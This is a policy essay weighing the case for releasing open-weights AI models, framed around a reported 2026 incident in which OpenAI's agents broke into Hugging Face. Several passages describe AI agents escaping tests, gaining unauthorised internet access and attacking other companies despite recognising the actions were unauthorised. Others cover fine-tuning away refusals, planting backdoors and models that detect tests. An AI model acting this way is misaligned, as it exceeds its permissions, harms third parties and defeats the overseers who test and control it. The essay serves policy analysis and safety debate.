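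He took the proposal to the UN Security Council on September 23. France called the meeting because of the OpenAI attack and a series of break-ins by Anthropic's models that summer, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also took part. Delangue spoke last, by video. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI. It's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, as transcribed in *Clement Delangue*, a collection of quotations on CEOInterviews.AI. By asymmetry he meant both that attackers have better AI than defenders and that a handful of companies and countries are ahead of all the others.

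*Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Delangue called for stronger global standards for monitoring AI and disclosing incidents, with mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the complete records of what the agents did and wrote. He repeated that closed models had blocked his team, and said the world needed open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself". He also warned that science-fiction imagery and human-like descriptions of AI stoke fear and lead to poor decisions. He credited "an Nvidia version" of GLM 5.2 with the defence, whereas the July disclosure had named Z.ai's own release. Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face three weeks before the briefing.

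"Asymmetry" covers several problems, and open weights help with some more than others. They clearly narrow the gap between a few companies and everyone else, and between countries that can train large models and countries that can't. They do less to reduce inequality in computing power, which Delangue also mentioned. They can bring attackers and defenders to the same level, but that doesn't determine which side wins.

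The case for disclosure is separate, because a company can report an incident without publishing any weights, as OpenAI did in August. It released a technical report and quoted the agents' reasoning, including remarks in which some recognised that their actions were unauthorised. It also gave METR's investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts. These were more useful for learning what happened in July than the weights would have been. An outsider with the weights could test whether the model tends to behave this way, but could not recover what hundreds of agents had written to each other.

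The same investigation shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote the full report, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the company's response. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, although agents had been using such message boards since May. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigators to get deeper access after incidents like this, so that they can check whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

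A legal duty could set the terms of an investigation in advance, instead of leaving them to the company involved. No US federal rule requires an AI company to report an attack by its agents, according to the commentator Alex Goryachev. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were inside Hugging Face. Full traces are also dangerous because they can contain working attack methods and live credentials. Hugging Face was glad that its own log had stayed in-house. It would make sense to give complete traces to investigators first and publish them only after the affected companies had repaired their systems. Delangue's proposal, as Stanciuc reported it, does not specify who should receive the traces.

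Delangue told the Council that similar incidents had happened inside the leading laboratories months before the July attack on his company, and OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident at RubyGems, a site that distributes software. OpenAI also admitted that an internal team had seen an agent get unauthorised internet access in late May. If the law had required OpenAI to report that, Hugging Face could have had about six weeks' warning, though few people in May would have guessed that the agents would later attack another company.

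## The case against releasing the most capable models

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also spoke at the Security Council meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to get official permission for the most powerful systems. He told the ambassadors that companies admit the catastrophic risks of their products "yet offer no convincing technical solutions."

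Bengio was talking mainly about closed laboratories, whose agents had escaped from tests that summer. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the threats he named were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Delangue also worries about concentration of power, and both men wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Of the three threats, publishing weights matters most for misuse, and it also limits what a licence can do. A regulator can withdraw permission from a company that runs a closed model, and the company can switch the model off. With an open-weights model, the regulator can act effectively only before release.

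Closed laboratories gain commercially from this argument, but others make it too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists Bengio and a Hugging Face researcher among its authors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written by staff at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. Both groups accept that open weights help research and spread power more widely. They worry about releasing models near the frontier, because people can then modify them freely, use them without oversight and keep sharing them indefinitely.

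### Releases that nobody can reverse

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model from the same company, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If someone found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not make anyone switch.

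A developer cannot take back a model after releasing it openly. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, waiting therefore has some value, because the developer can still open it later.

Waiting also has a downside. In his first reply, Delangue compares restricting AI to tying everyone's hands to prevent punching. The comparison is fair for a ban on ordinary models, which would burden millions of harmless users to stop a few bad ones, but it doesn't answer the point about irreversibility. A punch hurts one person, and the police can usually find whoever threw it, whereas one person with a capable hacking model can attack many targets from another country. Keeping a model closed also doesn't tie most people's hands, because they can still use it through the developer's service.

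Delangue's better reply is that restricted models leak. After a leak, attackers have the weights and most defenders don't, which is worse for defenders than an open release. But a leak might never happen, and a developer can make one less likely by spending more on security, whereas publication is certain to give attackers the weights.

### Safeguards and monitoring

To prevent misuse, closed developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and use separate software to screen its inputs and outputs. Someone running the weights on their own machine can leave out the screening software and remove the refusals through further training. Even training on harmless material can accidentally weaken the refusals.

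Researchers are trying to build refusals that survive such training. Casper and colleagues found that the designers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours a middle path on open weights, calls the methods promising but early-stage. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes ways of reducing the risks of open-weights models as immature.

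Few people have the skill and expensive hardware needed to remove safeguards from a very large model, but, as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so this harm is already happening.

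Safeguards on closed models also fail, since users find ways to trick the model, but the developer can then see the abuse, block the account and fix the weakness. This response may be slow, as when OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Delangue is right that such control is partly an illusion. But a developer that has published a model's weights has no equivalent, and the substitutes that Tse and colleagues suggest are weak. They include monitoring publicly hosted copies and inferring how people use open models from abuse of similar closed ones.

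### Reading weights and reading code

Model weights are also harder to inspect than source code, which weakens Delangue's comparison with open-source software. A programmer reading source code can often follow what each part does, find the faulty line and fix it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that can't be read this way. Researchers can use them to trace some behaviours, but they mostly have to run the model to find out what it can do.

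Even developers, who also have the training data and code, are in this position. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, found that its Kimi models' hacking ability rose during training, though it had not set out to teach hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) attributes the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks among later training exercises.

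Testing is also becoming less reliable, because frontier models can increasingly tell a test from real use. Some faults may never show up in a test. Many people often modify the same open model, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A tester who doesn't know those conditions could easily miss it.

Access to weights is still valuable because some research on how models work is impossible without it. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. But selected auditors can do much of this work without a public release. The general public is much less likely to spot a flaw by inspecting weights than by reading code, and any fix reaches only the users who choose to install it.

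### GPT-2 and the risk of extinction

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Delangue argues that the fears proved overblown, and he is right about GPT-2. The episode is a good reason to require evidence before accepting a laboratory's warning.

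GPT-2's harmless release shows that a model with its abilities was safe to publish, but it is little evidence about far stronger models. GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, which spammers could already do for themselves, so the worst it could plausibly add was more bad text. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into, but GPT-2 could not have begun the task.

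Delangue's reply about extinction has the same weakness. At a WIRED event in Miami in November 2026, he put the probability of AI causing human extinction at close to zero, according to a Chinese report, 环球网's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”几乎为零 封闭开发模式更值得警惕* (2026). He thought the more realistic danger was a few large companies developing frontier models in secret. His remedy was for more developers to build and examine models in the open, so that they could keep one another in check.

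Even if Delangue is right about extinction, most of the case against release still holds, because hacking and abuse images are serious harms whether or not they threaten humanity. His claim is also no help in deciding which models are safe to publish. In his favor, Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The best-known case of agents escaping their developer's control, the July attack, began inside a closed laboratory. Someone who fears extinction much more than Delangue does could therefore still think that publishing weights adds little to the risk, unless their fear is of deliberate misuse, such as a biological weapon.

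### Whether release helps attackers or defenders

Delangue's remaining reply, that defenders gain from the same tools as attackers, is the only one that could answer the misuse objection directly. If release prevents more harm than it causes, it is justified despite the loss of control over the weights. Judging this requires estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools.

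How much a release adds to existing tools depends on which tools are counted. If the best closed models count, releasing Kimi K3 added nothing in hacking, because UK AISI and CAISI found it far weaker than those models. Given 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated network attack, they reached step 28.5 on average, while K3 reached step 17.

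But the institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the comparison, and attackers can't normally get those models without safeguards. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A fairer baseline for an attacker is GLM 5.2, the best open-weights model at hacking before K3, which reached step 11. K3 was a moderate step up from it.

The delay between closed and open models also lets closed developers give strong models to vetted defenders, who can look for vulnerabilities before attackers have an equally good tool. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British institute AISI, found that recent open-weights models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's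 warning that cheap, capable open models leave defenders less time to prepare.

These tests measure how well a model attacks, but they don't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a release, because defenders can use much the same skill to find and fix vulnerabilities. A browser maker can send a patch to most users within days, but a hospital running old software may not be able to patch it at all, even if an open model finds the vulnerability for free. Release probably helps well-staffed defenders and hurts neglected systems, at least at first. Hugging Face's experience in July is evidence only about well-staffed defenders.

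Tse and colleagues propose rules that depend on how capable a model is. Models that exceed the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and outside audits before release, while models well below that level would need only light checks. The light checks are close to what Delangue asked for in June, but the strict ones would apply to the models he wants defenders to have. The framework would also suspend the release of any model that crossed certain danger thresholds, which are lower for open models than for closed ones because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards.

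Z.ai has already put some of this into practice. With GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Delangue has criticised restricted releases of this kind, but this one came from a developer he relies on as an example, and it still ended with the weights being public.

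### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before publishing its weights. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by removing security-related material from the later stages of training while keeping general programming tasks. It announced the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November.

Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. For each one, the model received the program's code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

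| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a model that can exploit most of the flaws in the test. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. Judging by the results, hacking ability seems to come largely from being good at programming.

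Moonshot's defence was partly about marginal risk. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access would help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But under this standard, each release becomes the baseline for the next. K3.1 Pro looks acceptable compared with DeepSeek's model, and the next release will look acceptable compared with K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up in this way even when each release seems harmless by itself.

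Leaving dangerous material out of training from the start has worked better in biology. Studies found that models which had never learned such material resisted later attempts to teach it far better than models corrected after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated subjects. But a model that lacks the knowledge can still use it if someone supplies a textbook or connects the model to a search engine. OpenAI also found that one version of the method had little effect on gpt-oss.

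Casper and colleagues think that filtering training data works best when developers can leave out a whole field of science. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence use much the same knowledge. K3.1 Pro is only a partial test, because Moonshot built it on K3's existing base and could not remove what K3 had already learned. Its scores also measure the model as released, before anyone has tried to train the missing skills back in. Developers seldom publish tests done after such retraining. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weights model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harm before release to see how dangerous it could become.

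### Who answers for the harm

When a closed model causes harm, there is at least an obvious company to blame. After the July attack, a coalition of campaign groups published an open letter tracing the incident to OpenAI's own decisions, since the company had designed the test, set the agents' goals and controlled the safeguards (Public Citizen, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, 2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

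Suppose instead that criminals had attacked Hugging Face with a modified open-weights model. The developer could say that it had released the model with safeguards and a licence that forbade hacking. Whoever removed the safeguards might be anonymous, and the site that hosted the altered copy could say that it had millions of others to check. The criminals would be the most guilty but also the hardest to find. Tse and colleagues treat how to divide responsibility in such cases as unsettled. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly settles it by giving a provider's duties to anyone who changes a model enough, but a regulator still has to find that person.

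One likely result is more pressure on hosts. Tse and colleagues name Hugging Face among the platforms where oversight of open models happens, and expect identity checks and monitoring of use to shift to these platforms. Delangue therefore has a direct business interest in how legislators divide the blame.

Delangue counters that outsiders cannot hold a company to account for what they cannot see. The July attack partly supports him, because a closed developer is identifiable only when someone can connect it to the harm. Hugging Face did not know who had broken in until OpenAI recognised its own agents and said so. If OpenAI had kept quiet, California might have had nobody to sue.

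Delangue has proposed a duty to report attacks, which would help to make that connection and wouldn't require anyone to publish weights. He has also called for liability laws for autonomous agents. These would be fairly easy to apply to a laboratory that runs its own agents and has reported an attack, but much harder to apply to someone who downloaded a model anonymously.
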